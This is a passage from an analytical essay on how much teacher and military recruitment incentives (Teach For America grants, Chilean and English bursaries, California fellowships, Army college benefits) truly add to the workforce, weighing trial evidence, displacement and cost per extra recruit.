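The two figures are on different scales because Dobbie and Fryer calculated the effect per person who completed the two years. Dividing the third-year effect here, 0.44, by 1.53 puts it on the same scale and gives 29 points. Leaving out people with no records, instead of counting them as non-teachers, raises the third-year effect to 0.64 and the result to 42 points. The two studies' central estimates are therefore fairly close, but the margin of error around the 29 points runs from well below zero to about 90,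 which is too wide to tell whether the studies agree.

The true effects in the two studies might differ for several reasons. The cutoff comparison covers people whom Teach For America narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, while everyone in the money experiment already had an offer. Rejection may have put some people off teaching, whereas nearly three quarters of the neediest people in the money experiment taught in the first year even without extra money. The cutoff result also comes from the aftermath of a recession and includes school staff who do not teach.

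The third-year data are weak too. Teach For America's records stop after two years, so the researchers had only the survey and the web search. They tested these sources by using them to measure whether the money had made people join Teach For America in the first year. With the survey and web search alone, they would have found no effect, although the real one was large and well established. The same sources could easily miss a real effect in year three.

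The May 2018 survey alone had given a much higher figure. Among respondents, each extra $100 raised the share teaching two years later by 1.16 percentage points. Coffman and colleagues compared this with the roughly 2 points that $100 had added to the share who joined, and concluded that people who joined were about 50 points more likely to be teaching two years later, similar to the result of the cutoff study. But the 2-point figure covers all applicants, including those who didn't answer the survey. Among respondents, the effect on joining was 1.57 points, which would make the estimate 74 points instead of 50.

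For applicants due to start in 2016 and 2017, the "two years later" answers were predictions. Many people who expect to be teaching in two years change their minds. In the follow-up, Coffman and colleagues overruled a prediction when public records showed that the person was not teaching. If they had accepted every prediction, the third-year effect would have been 0.60 points instead of 0.44. Optimism therefore explains only part of the gap between the two papers, and chance and who answered the survey probably explain the rest. The follow-up deserves more weight because it covers far more people and relies less on their predictions, but it does not establish whether the money had a lasting effect on the number of teachers.

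### What an extra recruit costs

A windfall payment is an incentive paid to someone who would have joined without it. Windfalls may take up most of the money in any broad incentive scheme, because an organisation usually cannot tell who needs persuading. Teach For America could tell, at least roughly, from the financial information it had already collected.

If 1,000 people apply for transition money, Teach For America could offer an extra $600 grant either to the neediest 100 or to everyone. In this example, 61% of the neediest and 74% of the others would join without the extra grant, as in the experiment's first two years. The grant is assumed to raise the joining rate by 11.4 percentage points among the neediest and to have no effect on anyone else. People who do not start teaching have to repay their grants, so only those who join keep the money.

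| | Grant for the neediest tenth | Grant for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Would have joined anyway | 61 | 727 |
| Extra programme entrants | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Total grants kept | $43,400 | $443,000 |
| Cost per extra programme entrant | $3,800 | $39,000 |
| Cost per additional teacher in year one | $5,900 | $60,000 |

The last row divides the cost per extra programme entrant by the additional share of 65%. Both schemes recruit the same 11.4 people, but the universal one costs ten times as much because it also pays 666 better-off applicants who would have joined without it. Even in the targeted scheme, about 84% of the money goes to people who would have joined anyway. The targeted scheme is still cheap because $600 is a small sum and the neediest applicants respond strongly to it.

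Loans cost even less. Coffman and colleagues estimate a cost of $186 in interest for each extra recruit from the neediest tenth, assuming that everyone repays on time. That assumption is optimistic for people with $6,500 of credit card debt. But if 10% of the money were never repaid, offering a $600 loan to 100 of the neediest would lose about $4,400 and bring in 12 extra recruits, adding only about $360 to the cost of each.

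In the follow-up, Coffman and colleagues calculated that each extra year of teaching, whether with Teach For America or elsewhere, cost $328 assuming 6% interest, or $647 if the money has no effect after the first year. The second figure is safer because the later effects are uncertain. Both leave out the cost of running the scheme, including checking bank balances and debts.

Teach For America now offers transition money much more widely. According to *Teach, Lead, and Launch Your Career, All Majors Welcome*, a job advertisement on UNC Charlotte's careers site, every new recruit gets between $3,000 and $6,500, depending on the region. Some recruits from low-income backgrounds automatically get another $3,000, and anyone can apply for further grants and loans based on need. If applicants still behaved as they did in 2015 to 2017, much of the universal payment would be a windfall for people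 with savings.

The experiment cannot show whether the change was a mistake, because applicants learned the size of their package only after they had applied to Teach For America, and in most cases after they had accepted a place. An advertised payment can also attract people who would not otherwise have applied, and the researchers could not measure that effect.

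## Who would have taught the class instead

A new teacher helps a school only if they are better than whoever would otherwise have had the job. The net-addition formula accounts for this through the share of posts that others would have filled equally well. Tracing applicants' careers cannot reveal that share, so researchers have compared how much pupils learn from Teach For America recruits and from other teachers in the same school.

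Simply comparing test scores would be misleading because head teachers decide who teaches whom. They may give a difficult class to their most experienced teacher, or to a newcomer who is in no position to refuse. In three large trials, the research company Mathematica avoided this problem by finding schools where a recruit and another teacher taught the same grade or course, then randomly assigning pupils to one or the other. Any gap in the classes' later scores should therefore come from the teachers.

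Nobody randomly assigned people to Teach For America, so the gap combines the effects of who the programme attracts, how it selects them and how it trains them. A school choosing between two candidates can still use the result, because it only needs to know who will teach better.

### Three trials

*The Effects of Teach For America on Students* (Decker, Mayer and Glazerman, 2004) compared 44 classes taught by current or former Teach For America recruits with 56 taught by other teachers. The trial covered nearly 2,000 pupils at 17 primary schools in six of the organisation's regions, and more than 95% of the pupils were poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper lunches. After a year, the recruits' pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths, which the researchers equate to about one extra month of teaching. The difference in reading was 0.03 standard deviations, which was statistically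 indistinguishable from zero.

*The Effectiveness of Secondary Math Teachers from Teach For America and the Teaching Fellows Programs* (Clark, Chiang and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar trial with 4,573 pupils and 136 maths teachers in 45 secondary schools. The recruits' pupils scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than other teachers' pupils, enough to move the average pupil from the 27th percentile to the 30th. The difference was 0.06 when the other teachers had trained by the traditional route and 0.09 when they had come through less selective alternative routes.

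Clark and colleagues translate their effect of 0.07 standard deviations into 2.6 months of learning, while Decker and colleagues translate an effect twice as large into only one month. The figures differ because older pupils' test scores rise slowly. The average American pupil in these grades gains only 0.27 standard deviations a year in maths, so 0.07 is about a quarter of a ten-month school year. Months are therefore a poor way to compare the trials. Standard deviations are better, but Decker and colleagues used the spread of scores among their own pupils, which was narrower than the national spread. On the national scale, their effect would be about 0.11.

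The latest trial was less favourable. In 2010, Teach For America won a $50 million federal grant to expand, on condition that it commissioned an independent evaluation. *Impacts of the Teach For America Investing in Innovation Scale-Up* (Clark, Isenberg and colleagues, 2015) compared 66 recruits with 90 other teachers in 36 primary schools. According to the researchers' summary of the trial, the recruits' pupils finished the year at the 31st percentile in maths and the 35th in reading, compared with the 30th and 34th for the other teachers' pupils. Neither difference was statistically significant. Recruits raised reading scores by 0.12 standard deviations in classes up to grade 2, but this was the only significant result among several subgroups and could be due to chance.

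| Trial | Grades | Experience of comparison teachers | Comparison teachers from selective colleges | Recruits' advantage in maths (standard deviations) | Recruits' advantage in reading (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–03 | 1 to 5 | 6 years (median) | 2% | 0.15 | 0.03, not significant |
| 2009–11 | 6 to 12 | 10 years (average) | 23% | 0.07 | Not tested |
| 2012–13 | Pre-kindergarten to 5 | 14 years (average) | 40% | Not significant | Not significant |

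The recruits' advantage in maths may have disappeared because the recruits got worse or because the comparison teachers got better. Teach For America was growing fast, and the share of recruits satisfied with the programme fell from 64% to 57%. But the comparison teachers also had much more experience than those in the first trial, and 40% had attended selective colleges, up from 2%. Clark and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. If the comparison teachers were better, the recruits may have been as good as before but placed in schools that needed them less.

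The systematic review *What are the effects of Teach For America on Math, English Language Arts, and Science outcomes of K–12 students in the USA?* also advises school leaders to check who the comparison teachers were before drawing any conclusion from an average effect. The reviewers judged only four of 15 eligible studies good enough to pool.

### The colleague next door and the next candidate

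The trials compare recruits with colleagues who already work at the same school. Those colleagues would have been teaching their own classes even if the recruits had never come. The relevant comparison is with whoever would have filled the recruits' posts, and the trials did not observe those people.

Decker and colleagues recognised this difficulty and compared recruits with two groups. The first was all other teachers, who reflect the mix a pupil would normally meet at the school. The second was novices in their first three years, on the assumption that a school without a recruit would have hired another beginner. The recruits' advantage in maths was 0.26 standard deviations over novices and 0.15 over all other teachers, but the trial included only 15 classes taught by novices from other routes. The choice of comparison group made little difference in the 2013 trial, where new recruits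 were ahead of other novices by 0.08 and of more experienced teachers by 0.07. The 2015 trial found no significant difference between recruits and novices.

Over half of the 18 novices in the first trial had never done any practice teaching before taking a class of their own, and over half held only a temporary or emergency certificate. Their median age was 30, and only one had attended a competitive college. A Teach For America recruit with five weeks of summer training was therefore replacing someone with little more preparation, and sometimes less, rather than the trained specialist that critics of the programme often have in mind.

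Head teachers had chosen even these novices. If they choose reasonably well, the next person on the list would have been somewhat worse, and the trials understate what a recruit adds. The trials may overstate it in cities with other selective programmes. Clark and colleagues left graduates of such programmes out of the comparison group in 2013, including the Teaching Fellows, who are mostly people changing career. A school that missed out on a Teach For America recruit might well have hired one of these graduates.

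In *Supplying Disadvantaged Schools with Effective Teachers* (2014), a further analysis of the secondary maths trial, Chiang, Clark and McConnell call the existing colleagues the "best approximation" to the teachers pupils would otherwise have had. That is fair, but nobody has measured how good the approximation is.

### Enseña Chile

The same problem affects research on Enseña Chile, a programme modelled on Teach For America. *Teacher Preparation, Pre-College Human Capital and Student Learning*, an August 2026 working paper by De Gregorio, Neilson and Gallegos, uses maths tests that 3,756 pupils took at the start and end of the 2016 school year to estimate how much each of 114 teachers raised scores. It then links these estimates to the teachers' own university entrance exam results. The 37 Enseña Chile teachers were all in their first or second year.

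Enseña Chile teachers were 0.32 standard deviations less effective than the other teachers. This gap is measured in standard deviations of teacher effectiveness, not of pupils' scores, so it cannot be compared with the figures from the American trials. The sample deliberately included teachers from across the range of exam results. Adjusting the sample to resemble Chilean teachers nationally reduced the gap to 0.16, with a margin of error that includes zero.

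De Gregorio and colleagues split this gap into three parts. Enseña Chile teachers gained 0.25 from their much better exam results and lost 0.30 from being in their first year. The remaining 0.10 in favour of traditional teachers covers training, motivation and everything else, and is also indistinguishable from zero. Nobody assigned pupils or teachers at random, so these are associations, and teachers with high exam scores may get better results partly because of the schools where they work.

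The researchers say they never observed who would otherwise have taken the post, so any advice to schools about hiring is an interpretation, not an estimate. A different assumption about that person could reverse the result. Suppose the other candidates would have been in their first year just as often as the Enseña Chile teachers, with the exam results of typical Chilean teachers. If inexperience affects all beginners equally, the 0.30 cancels out and Enseña Chile teachers come out 0.15 ahead (0.25 − 0.10) instead of 0.16 behind. The true figure could easily be zero, and the assumption that inexperience affects all beginners equally is untested because the sample included no traditional teachers in their first year.

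Enseña Chile teachers did about as well as traditional teachers in the poorest schools but worse in schools with somewhat better-off pupils, where the traditional teachers were stronger. The numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern if a recruit's value depends mostly on how hard it is for a school to attract anyone else.

### Layoffs and empty posts

Displacement is most obvious when a district dismisses teachers while taking on programme recruits. In 2009, during the recession, the superintendent of the Charlotte-Mecklenburg schools in North Carolina laid off hundreds of teachers but spared about 100 from Teach For America. According to a *USA Today* report that July, he told the school board that the district had committed to the programme. The president of the Boston Teachers Union complained that recruits had replaced 20 dismissed teachers there.

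Teach For America replied that it was only one source of teachers in each region and that its recruits had to interview for jobs like everyone else. This answers the complaint that jobs were reserved for recruits better than the complaint that recruits displaced other teachers, because a recruit who wins an open competition still takes a post that a dismissed teacher could have filled. Open competition also does not account for Charlotte's decision to protect recruits when it was cutting staff. Recruits do not compete entirely like other applicants, either. Chiang and colleagues note that Teach For America's staff direct them to particular schools and may discuss placements with officials.

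Pupils in Charlotte may not have lost much, at least in test scores. In the trials, recruits were on average as good as their more experienced colleagues or slightly better, though the trials did not include schools during mass layoffs. But if a dismissed teacher gives up teaching and the recruit leaves two years later, the profession has one fewer teacher than before.

In the opposite case, no suitable teacher wants the post. American districts find it harder to fill vacancies in secondary maths, science and special education than in other subjects, and maths teachers tend to move from poorer schools to richer ones. If a school would otherwise have used a series of substitutes or cancelled the course, a recruit displaces no permanent teacher. The trials cannot show how much pupils gain in such cases, because they compared recruits with teachers schools had managed to hire. Pupils probably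 gain more than 0.07 standard deviations when the alternative is a series of substitutes.

A district with too many primary teachers may still be short of algebra teachers in the same year. An average displacement rate for Teach For America would therefore be of little use, even if somebody had calculated one. A district would learn more from its own records of how many qualified people applied for each post and how long similar posts had been vacant.

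### When the recruit leaves

A recruit who leaves after two years reopens the vacancy. In the first trial, only 11% of recruits expected to teach for as long as they were able or until retirement, compared with 69% of the novices from other routes. These figures measure plans rather than actual departures, and Decker and colleagues point out that teachers of all kinds leave poor schools quickly. They found no difference in how many left during the school year but had no data on later years.

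Critics argue that frequent departures leave pupils with an endless series of beginners. Chiang and colleagues tested this by comparing recruits in their first two years with teachers from other routes who had more than five years' experience. First-year recruits did about as well as these veterans, and second-year recruits raised maths scores by 0.13 standard deviations more. A school that refilled a post with a new recruit every two years would alternate between the two:

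(0 + 0.13) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

On these figures, even constant turnover would not lower pupils' maths results. The calculation is deliberately weighted against Teach For America, because it assumes that every recruit leaves after two years and that every other teacher stays long enough to become experienced. It also assumes, in the programme's favour, that another recruit is always available. Teach For America's intake fell steeply after 2012, so some districts that had relied on it must have had to find other teachers. The calculation also leaves out the cost of hiring and covers only secondary maths. In primary schools, the 2015 trial found no average advantage to offset that cost.

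Inexperience seems to matter more in Chile. Second-year Enseña Chile teachers were 0.60 standard deviations of teacher effectiveness ahead of first-year teachers. These were different people, so the second-year group may have been better from the start. De Gregorio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that teachers who stay only two years leave just as experience is helping them most, and that keeping them longer offers the largest measured gain.

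Turnover also inflates any count of people brought into teaching. Over ten years, five recruits can hold the same post in turn, each counted as a new teacher, though the school has only one of them at a time. Together they add ten years of teaching if the post would otherwise have stood empty, but none if someone else would have held it for the whole ten years. Years of teaching added are therefore a better measure than the number of entrants, especially for a programme with such a short commitment.

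### Effects on other teachers

Recruits could also change how well their colleagues teach. The trials would understate the recruits' value if they shared good lesson plans, because pupils in the comparison classes would benefit too, and overstate it if they took up colleagues' time with requests for help. In the 2015 trial, recruits reported spending less time than other teachers helping colleagues plan lessons, which makes a large benefit to colleagues less likely.

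In *Examining Spillover Effects from Teach For America Corps Members in Miami-Dade County Public Schools* (2014), Hansen, Backes and colleagues tested whether recruits made other teachers at their schools more effective. Teach For America had begun placing large groups of recruits in some of Miami's most disadvantaged schools, after previously spreading them more thinly. Maths results at many of these schools improved considerably, partly because the recruits themselves taught maths well. The researchers found no evidence that the other teachers had become more effective.

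## Scholarships, bursaries and bonuses for new teachers

Governments that are short of teachers often pay people to join the profession, either with a scholarship for a university course or with a bonus once they have a job. A scholarship that fills a training course may add few teachers, because many trainees never teach. A bonus for working in a poor school may add none if the people who accept it would otherwise have taught in a richer one. A payment's apparent effect can therefore depend on whether researchers counted people entering training, people entering teaching, or people moving between schools or subjects.

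### What recipients in Massachusetts said

In 1998, only 41% of candidates passed the basic skills section of Massachusetts' new licensing test for teachers. Legislators responded by offering $20,000 signing bonuses, in four annual instalments, to top students and people changing career, according to Education Week's *Recruitment & Retention* (2004). The law behind the scheme, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 19B*, gives its goal as attracting people who would otherwise not consider teaching.

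For *New Teachers and the Massachusetts Signing Bonus* (2004), Liu, Johnson and Peske interviewed 13 of the first 59 bonus recipients over time. They concluded that the money had very little influence on the recipients' decisions to enter teaching. If so, nearly all of it went to people who would have become teachers anyway.

Thirteen interviews are too few to establish this. Even if the researchers had picked the 13 at random and every one had truthfully said that the bonus made no difference, it could still have been decisive for about ten of the 59. Recipients may also have been reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they became teachers for the money. Their answers would then understate the bonus's effect, unlike those of McKenzie's prize winners, who gave the money too much credit.

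The bonus also came with a seven-week summer course modelled on Teach For America's (Education Week, 2001). Someone who could not afford a year of training might have joined because the course was short, and could truthfully have said that the $20,000 did not matter. The interviews help explain how people made their decisions, but they cannot show how many recipients would be teaching if the state had offered nothing.

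### Free tuition in Chile

In 2011, Chile began paying the tuition fees of strong students who chose to train as teachers. To get the scholarship, the Beca Vocación de Profesor, applicants generally needed to average at least 600 points in maths and language in the national university entrance exam, which put them in roughly the top 15%. They also had to promise to teach for three years in a publicly funded school within 12 years. If they broke this promise, the grant became a loan.

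*A Loanly Road to Teaching* (Rojas Souyet, 2025) compares students who scored just above and just below 600 points, using national records on 731,269 people who took the exam for entry in 2011 to 2013. The records track university enrolment, graduation and school employment for 12 years, so the study doesn't have the low survey response that weakens the Teach For America cutoff study. At the cutoff, the share of all exam-takers who accepted the scholarship rose by 9.2 percentage points, but the share who enrolled in teacher training rose by only about 3.1 points. This means that about two thirds of the recipients at the cutoff would have trained as teachers without the scholarship, and about a third were extra trainees.

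| Outcome for recipients at the cutoff | Share without the scholarship | Effect of the scholarship, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols in teacher training | 65.6% | 33.0 (4.1) |
| Graduates from teacher training | 44.3% | 16.9 (3.6) |
| Teaches in any school | 37.5% | 18.1 (3.3) |
| Teaches in a publicly funded school | 33.9% | 17.8 (3.2) |
| Teaches in one for at least three years | 25.8% | 13.6 (2.9) |

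The Chilean scholarship led 33% of recipients to enter teacher training who would not otherwise have done so, but it led only 18% to teach. Of every 100 recipients, about 56 taught at some point, including 38 who would have done so anyway. The 18% is about half the 37% estimated for marginal recruits to Teach For America, who had already graduated and started teaching within months. Chilean recipients first had to complete a course lasting almost five years, and only about half of the extra trainees graduated.

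Rojas Souyet also tested whether the threat of debt kept students on the path to teaching. Among trainees just below the cutoff, who almost never had the scholarship, 54.9% went on to teach. If the extra trainees had gone on to teach at the same rate, the scholarship would have raised the share who taught by 0.33 × 54.9, or 18.1 points, which is exactly the estimated effect. The scholarship therefore seems to have changed who started training without affecting whether trainees went on to teach.

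The extra trainees do not appear to be people who would have entered teacher training later anyway. Nearly 40% of them would otherwise have stayed out of university that year, probably to retake the exam. But the effect on ever enrolling in teacher training was 32.8 percentage points, almost the same as the immediate effect, so students just below the cutoff did not catch up later. An earlier cutoff study by Neilson, Gallegos and Calle (2022), which followed students for eight years, also found that the scholarship raised the number who became teachers.

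These results apply to students with about 600 points, while those with 700 may have had better offers from other professions. The scores also bunch unevenly around 600, which can indicate manipulation. However, Rojas Souyet found similar bunching at scores where nothing was at stake, and the results held without the students closest to the cutoff.

It took about 5.5 scholarships to produce one extra teacher. A full scholarship was worth up to $15,000, so each extra teacher required as much as $83,000 in scholarships. The net cost to the government was lower because many recipients gave up another grant that would have covered about 80% of their tuition, and others had to repay some of the money. Before the scheme began, only about 5% of comparable students had careers that would have met its original terms. The government later relaxed the terms repeatedly. If it hadn't, about 95% of recipients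 would have had to repay everything.

Rojas Souyet did not study whether the extra teachers displaced others. Even if they did, the policy may not have failed, because Chile wanted academically stronger teachers. A high-scoring recruit who takes a post that a weaker candidate would have filled serves that aim without making the profession larger.

### England's bursaries

England pays tax-free bursaries to trainee teachers in subjects with shortages, at a cost of £181 million in 2023/24. Staufenberg, in *Trainee teachers with bursaries are less likely to get teaching jobs*, reported that the government's first analysis found trainees with bursaries less likely to go on to teach than those without, and those with larger bursaries less likely than those with smaller ones. But the largest bursaries go to subjects such as physics and maths, whose graduates have the best-paid alternatives to teaching,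 so these trainees might have been even less likely to teach without the money.

McLean, Tang and Worth (2023), of the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), avoided this problem in *The impact of training bursaries on teacher recruitment and retention* by comparing each subject with itself over time. If the geography bursary rose, for example, they credited it only with the growth in geography trainees beyond the growth in subjects whose bursaries did not change. Their analysis covered all subjects and everyone who began training between 2012/13 and 2020/21.

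McLean and colleagues found that an extra £10,000 was associated with 18% more trainees overall. The estimate rose from 7% (not statistically significant) for the first three years to 13% for the next three and 34% for the last three. The government capped the number of trainees during much of the 2010s, which may have limited the earlier effects. They therefore based their later calculations on 29%, a figure from previous research on applications.

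The method can overstate the effect of bursaries when trainees switch between subjects. If a bursary persuades five of 100 history trainees to switch to a geography course that also had 100, geography gains 5% and history loses 5%. The estimated effect is then 10%, though England has no extra trainees. Switching is most likely between similar subjects, such as maths and physics, which an engineering graduate could teach equally well. The method can also understate the effect if the government raises bursaries in subjects where it expects recruitment to fall.

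McLean and colleagues calculated how much £1 million would raise the bursary in a subject with 100 trainees, after paying £22,000 to train each extra person. The other figures in the table below follow from their 29% estimate and from how many trainees usually become teachers and stay. Of every 100 trainees, 66 start teaching in state schools and 41 are still there after five years.

| Existing bursary | Increase | Extra trainees | Extra who start teaching | Extra still teaching after five years | Cost per extra teacher who starts |
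|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £5,560 | 16 | 10.6 | 6.6 | £94,000 |
| £15,000 | £4,540 | 13 | 8.7 | 5.4 | £115,000 |
| £30,000 | £3,820 | 11 | 7.3 | 4.5 | £137,000 |

In the first row, 100 of the 116 trainees would have trained anyway, and they receive 86% of the bursary money. An increase costs more per teacher where the bursary is already high, because each extra trainee also receives the existing amount. Using the 18% estimate instead of 29% raises the £94,000 in the first row to about £128,000.

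These costs are based on the assumption that people who train because of a bursary are as likely as other trainees to become teachers and stay. McLean and colleagues found no significant effect of bursaries on the share of trainees who qualified or the share of new teachers who stayed in each of the next five years. The share of qualified trainees who started teaching rose slightly, possibly because of the pandemic.

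But these averages cover everyone who trained, and the extra trainees are a minority. If a £10,000 increase raises the number of trainees from 100 to 129, and the extra 29 are ten percentage points less likely to stay, the overall retention rate falls by only about two points. The margin of error for the extra trainees is more than four times as wide as for the whole group. Bursary recruits are therefore unlikely to have left en masse, but a smaller difference in retention could easily have gone undetected.

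The government has tried paying maths teachers later instead. It cut their training bursary from £25,000 to £20,000 and added payments in the third and fifth years of teaching. According to Tes' *ITT*, *Evaluation of the phased maths bursaries pilot* (CFE Research and FFT Education Datalab, 2023) estimated that the change reduced the number of maths trainees by 10% to 15%, and that schools gained at most 94 teachers through better retention but lost 275 through lower recruitment. The estimated fall in trainees is consistent with the 29% figure, which implies a fall of about 14.5% for a £5,000 cut. McLean and colleagues had judged bursaries and early-career payments to be about equally good value, but a later simulation in NFER's *Do retention payments for early career teachers work?* found bursaries to be considerably better value.

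Recent events in England show why simply comparing one year with the next would mislead. For courses starting in 2026, the government cut the geography and biology bursaries by £21,000 each and abolished those for English, art, music and religious education. NFER estimated that the cuts alone could mean 2,400 fewer trainees, yet recruitment improved. *What next for teacher hiring now that targets are being met?* (Worth, December 2026) attributed the improvement to a mix of market forces and warned that a further round of cuts would make the remaining problems worse. Recruitment might have improved more without the first cuts.

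Candidates do seem to pay attention to the money. In November 2026, while candidates waited to learn which subjects would have bursaries the following year, applications were 19% lower than a year before, with the biggest falls in shortage subjects (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *ITT applications down 19% amid bursaries uncertainty*). Some candidates were probably only delaying their applications. On 3 December the government cut most bursaries again, though it restored those for music and religious education (Lucas, 2026, *DfE slashes most teacher training bursaries again*).

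Bursaries also affect who trains and where they work. McLean and colleagues found that a £10,000 increase in the bursary in England raised the share of trainees aged 40 or over by 2.8 percentage points and the share who were men by 2.7 points. In Chile too, the students the scholarship drew into training were older and more often male than those who would have trained anyway. The increase in England also raised the share of new teachers working in the most deprived fifth of schools by about one point, although the bursary did not require them to work there.

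### Moving teachers to the schools that need them

California's Governor's Teaching Fellowship paid people specifically to work in such schools. In 2000–01 and 2001–02, the state gave $20,000 each to about 1,200 trainee teachers with strong academic records. Recipients had to teach for four years in schools ranked in the bottom half of the state for performance, or repay $5,000 for each year they missed. Only people already enrolled in teacher training could apply, so the fellowship was not designed to bring anyone into training.

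A selection committee chose the fellows, so they might have differed from other trainees in ways that affected where they worked. To address this, Steele, Murnane and Willett (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives Help Low-Performing Schools Attract and Keep Academically Talented Teachers?*, made use of the fellowship's short life of two years. They had records of 27,106 trainees with contracts under a separate loan-forgiveness scheme, some of whom had trained before or after those years. The state did little to publicise the fellowship and announced it in mid-November of the first year, so few people could have timed their training to qualify.

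The researchers also made use of the fact that some groups were much more likely to win a fellowship. In the two years it was available, trainees at the University of California were about 22 percentage points more likely to get one than similar trainees at independent colleges. If the fellowship drew trainees to low-performing schools, the share of University of California trainees going to those schools should have risen in those years relative to the share from independent colleges. A relative rise of 6 points, for example, would imply that the fellowship made recipients 6 ÷ 22, or about 27 percentage points, more likely to go to such a school.

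Steele and colleagues combined all the groups and estimated that the fellowship made recipients 28 percentage points more likely to start work in a low-performing school within two years (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 41.6). Of the 718 recipients in the records, 392 started in such schools. An effect of 28 points amounts to about 200 recipients, so roughly half of the 392 would not otherwise have worked there.

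A simple comparison of recipients with similar trainees who had no fellowship showed a gap of only 14 points. This understated the programme's effect, because the committee had apparently picked people who were less likely than others to choose these schools, perhaps because they had better offers.

The estimate depends heavily on University of California trainees, and the technology industry collapsed around the time the first fellows were looking for jobs. If that left highly qualified graduates with fewer alternatives, some of the effect attributed to the fellowship could be due to the collapse. The result changed little when Steele and colleagues left out the earlier or the later years, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Their data also exclude trainees without student loans, who may have needed the money less.

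About 75% of the teachers who started in low-performing schools were still in such schools in their fourth year, whether or not they had a fellowship. The fellowship may still have affected retention, because recipients who would otherwise have left early may have stayed to avoid repaying $5,000 a year. The records end after the fourth year, so they don't show how many recipients left once they could do so without repaying.

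After subtracting repayments, the state spent about $69,100 for each teacher it brought to a low-performing school. The cost of each extra teacher in the profession is unknown, because the study does not separate any of the 200 who would not have taught without the fellowship from those who would have taught in better schools. If all 200 would have taught elsewhere, the fellowship's additional share is zero for the profession and 28% for low-performing schools. The state could still gain teachers if the fellows filled posts that would have stayed empty and the schools they turned down hired people who would otherwise have left teaching.

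The fellowship could have achieved its purpose even if it brought no more people into teaching. Pupils in poor and low-achieving schools are more likely to have teachers with little experience and weak academic records, and the state wanted to change that. Whether moving teachers to needier schools was worth $69,100 each depends on how much more pupils at those schools gained than pupils at the other schools lost. Steele and colleagues had no data on pupils' results, and they note that academic talent explains only a small part of why some teachers raise results more than others.

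## Army enlistment bonuses and college benefits

California's fellowship may have moved 200 teachers to needier schools without adding any to the profession. It is similarly unclear whether the money the US military offers recruits brings in more people, and this money can affect more choices than the fellowship did. A bonus can change the service, occupation, length of term or training start date chosen by someone who would have enlisted anyway.

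Polich, Dertouzos and Press (1986) describe in *The Enlistment Bonus Experiment* how men joined the Army in the early 1980s. A recruiter persuaded a young man to apply, and the applicant took a three-hour aptitude test that included the Armed Forces Qualification Test. If he scored high enough, he travelled to one of 66 regional stations for a medical examination. He met a job counsellor only after the examination, and the counsellor offered him places on training courses starting in the next 12 months. They usually settled on an occupation first and then on a term of two, three or four years. About 90% of those who passed the medical enlisted within a year. Most applicants had therefore more or less decided to join before they discussed occupations, so a bonus tied to an occupation could more easily change their choice of job than their decision to enlist.

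Researchers usually count only high-quality enlistments, meaning recruits with a high-school diploma and a score in the top half of young people (50 or above) on the qualification test. The Army could always find enough volunteers who were less qualified. In 1980 it enlisted 149,000 men with no previous service, of whom only 22% were high-quality. An extra high-quality recruit therefore mostly replaced a less qualified one, which raised the quality of the Army's soldiers rather than their number, much as Chile hoped to get better teachers.

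### College money, 1980–81

The GI Bill had paid for veterans' education since the Second World War. For people who enlisted from 1977 onwards, Congress replaced it with a less generous scheme, in which recruits saved up to $2,700 from their pay and the government added two dollars for every dollar they saved. Recruiting then went badly, though nobody could show that the change caused this.

The military tested better benefits in 1979, but the Army offered them almost everywhere, leaving less than 7% of the country for comparison. *The Multiple Option Recruiting Experiment* (Haggstrom, Blaschke and colleagues, 1981) found no sizeable response to any of the options. The estimated gain from the Army's basic college benefit was 7.3%, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so it could easily have been chance.

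Congress then ordered a bigger experiment, the Educational Assistance Test Program, which ran from December 1980 to September 1981. *Enlistment Effects and Policy Implications of the Educational Assistance Test Program* (Fernandez, 1982) reports the results. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, randomly assigned 67 recruiting areas to four groups, keeping the groups similar in past enlistment, unemployment, wages and location. This time just over half the country kept the existing benefits.

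| College benefit offered | Share of country | Army | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme, with up to $6,000 extra in the Army only | 51% | Comparison | Comparison | Comparison |
| Same, but with up to $12,000 extra in the Army | 19% | +9.1%* | +9.8%* | +2.7% |
| Existing scheme, with the government paying the recruit's share | 15% | +1.3% | +3.9% | +5.5%* |
| $1,200 a year for tuition and $300 a month to live on, in all services | 15% | −5.7%* | +10.5%* | +7.8%* |

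The percentages are effects on high-quality enlistments by men, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level. Only high-quality recruits who entered designated occupations could get the new benefits. In the Army, 57% of high-quality men entered these occupations, compared with 18% in the Air Force and 10% in the Navy.

Army recruiting improved everywhere in 1981, so the comparison areas were needed to isolate the effect of the offer. High-quality enlistments rose by 32.3% where the Army offered $12,000 and by 21.7% in the comparison areas, where nothing had changed. Dividing 1.323 by 1.217 gives an effect of 8.7%, which became 9.1% after Fernandez adjusted for local labour markets and the number of recruiters.

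The Army does not seem to have drawn its extra recruits from the other services, since neither the Navy nor the Air Force lost recruits in the same areas. The Navy even appeared to gain 9.8% more recruits, though it had offered nothing new. Fernandez thought this increase was implausibly large, found no such gain in the following year's data, and settled on an estimate of about 5%. Army advertising may have interested some young men in military service who then preferred the Navy.

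When all the services offered the same tuition and living allowance, the Army lost the advantage of its extra $6,000, and recruits apparently moved between services. The Army enlisted 4,284 high-quality men in those areas, about 280 fewer than the roughly 4,560 expected from the growth in comparison areas. The Air Force enlisted about 300 more than expected. Both differences have margins of error about as large as the differences themselves, and nobody traced individual recruits. But anyone looking only at the Air Force's records would have credited the benefit with 300 extra recruits, even though the two services together gained hardly any.

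The benefits also changed which jobs people took. Where the Army offered $12,000, enlistments rose by 17% in the qualifying occupations and fell by 1% in the others. At first, most of the qualifying occupations were combat jobs. In March 1981 the Army added clerks, cooks, drivers and others, and enlistments in the added occupations rose by 57% relative to the comparison areas. The relative gain in combat jobs fell from 16% to less than 8%. Evidently, many men who would have joined the infantry for the college money chose jobs such as clerk once those also qualified.

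About half of the extra Air Force recruits attracted by the tuition and living allowance chose occupations that did not qualify for it. They may have come because of an advertisement for college money and then preferred another job. A benefit limited to a few occupations therefore costs less than it appears to, because some of the people it attracts never receive it.

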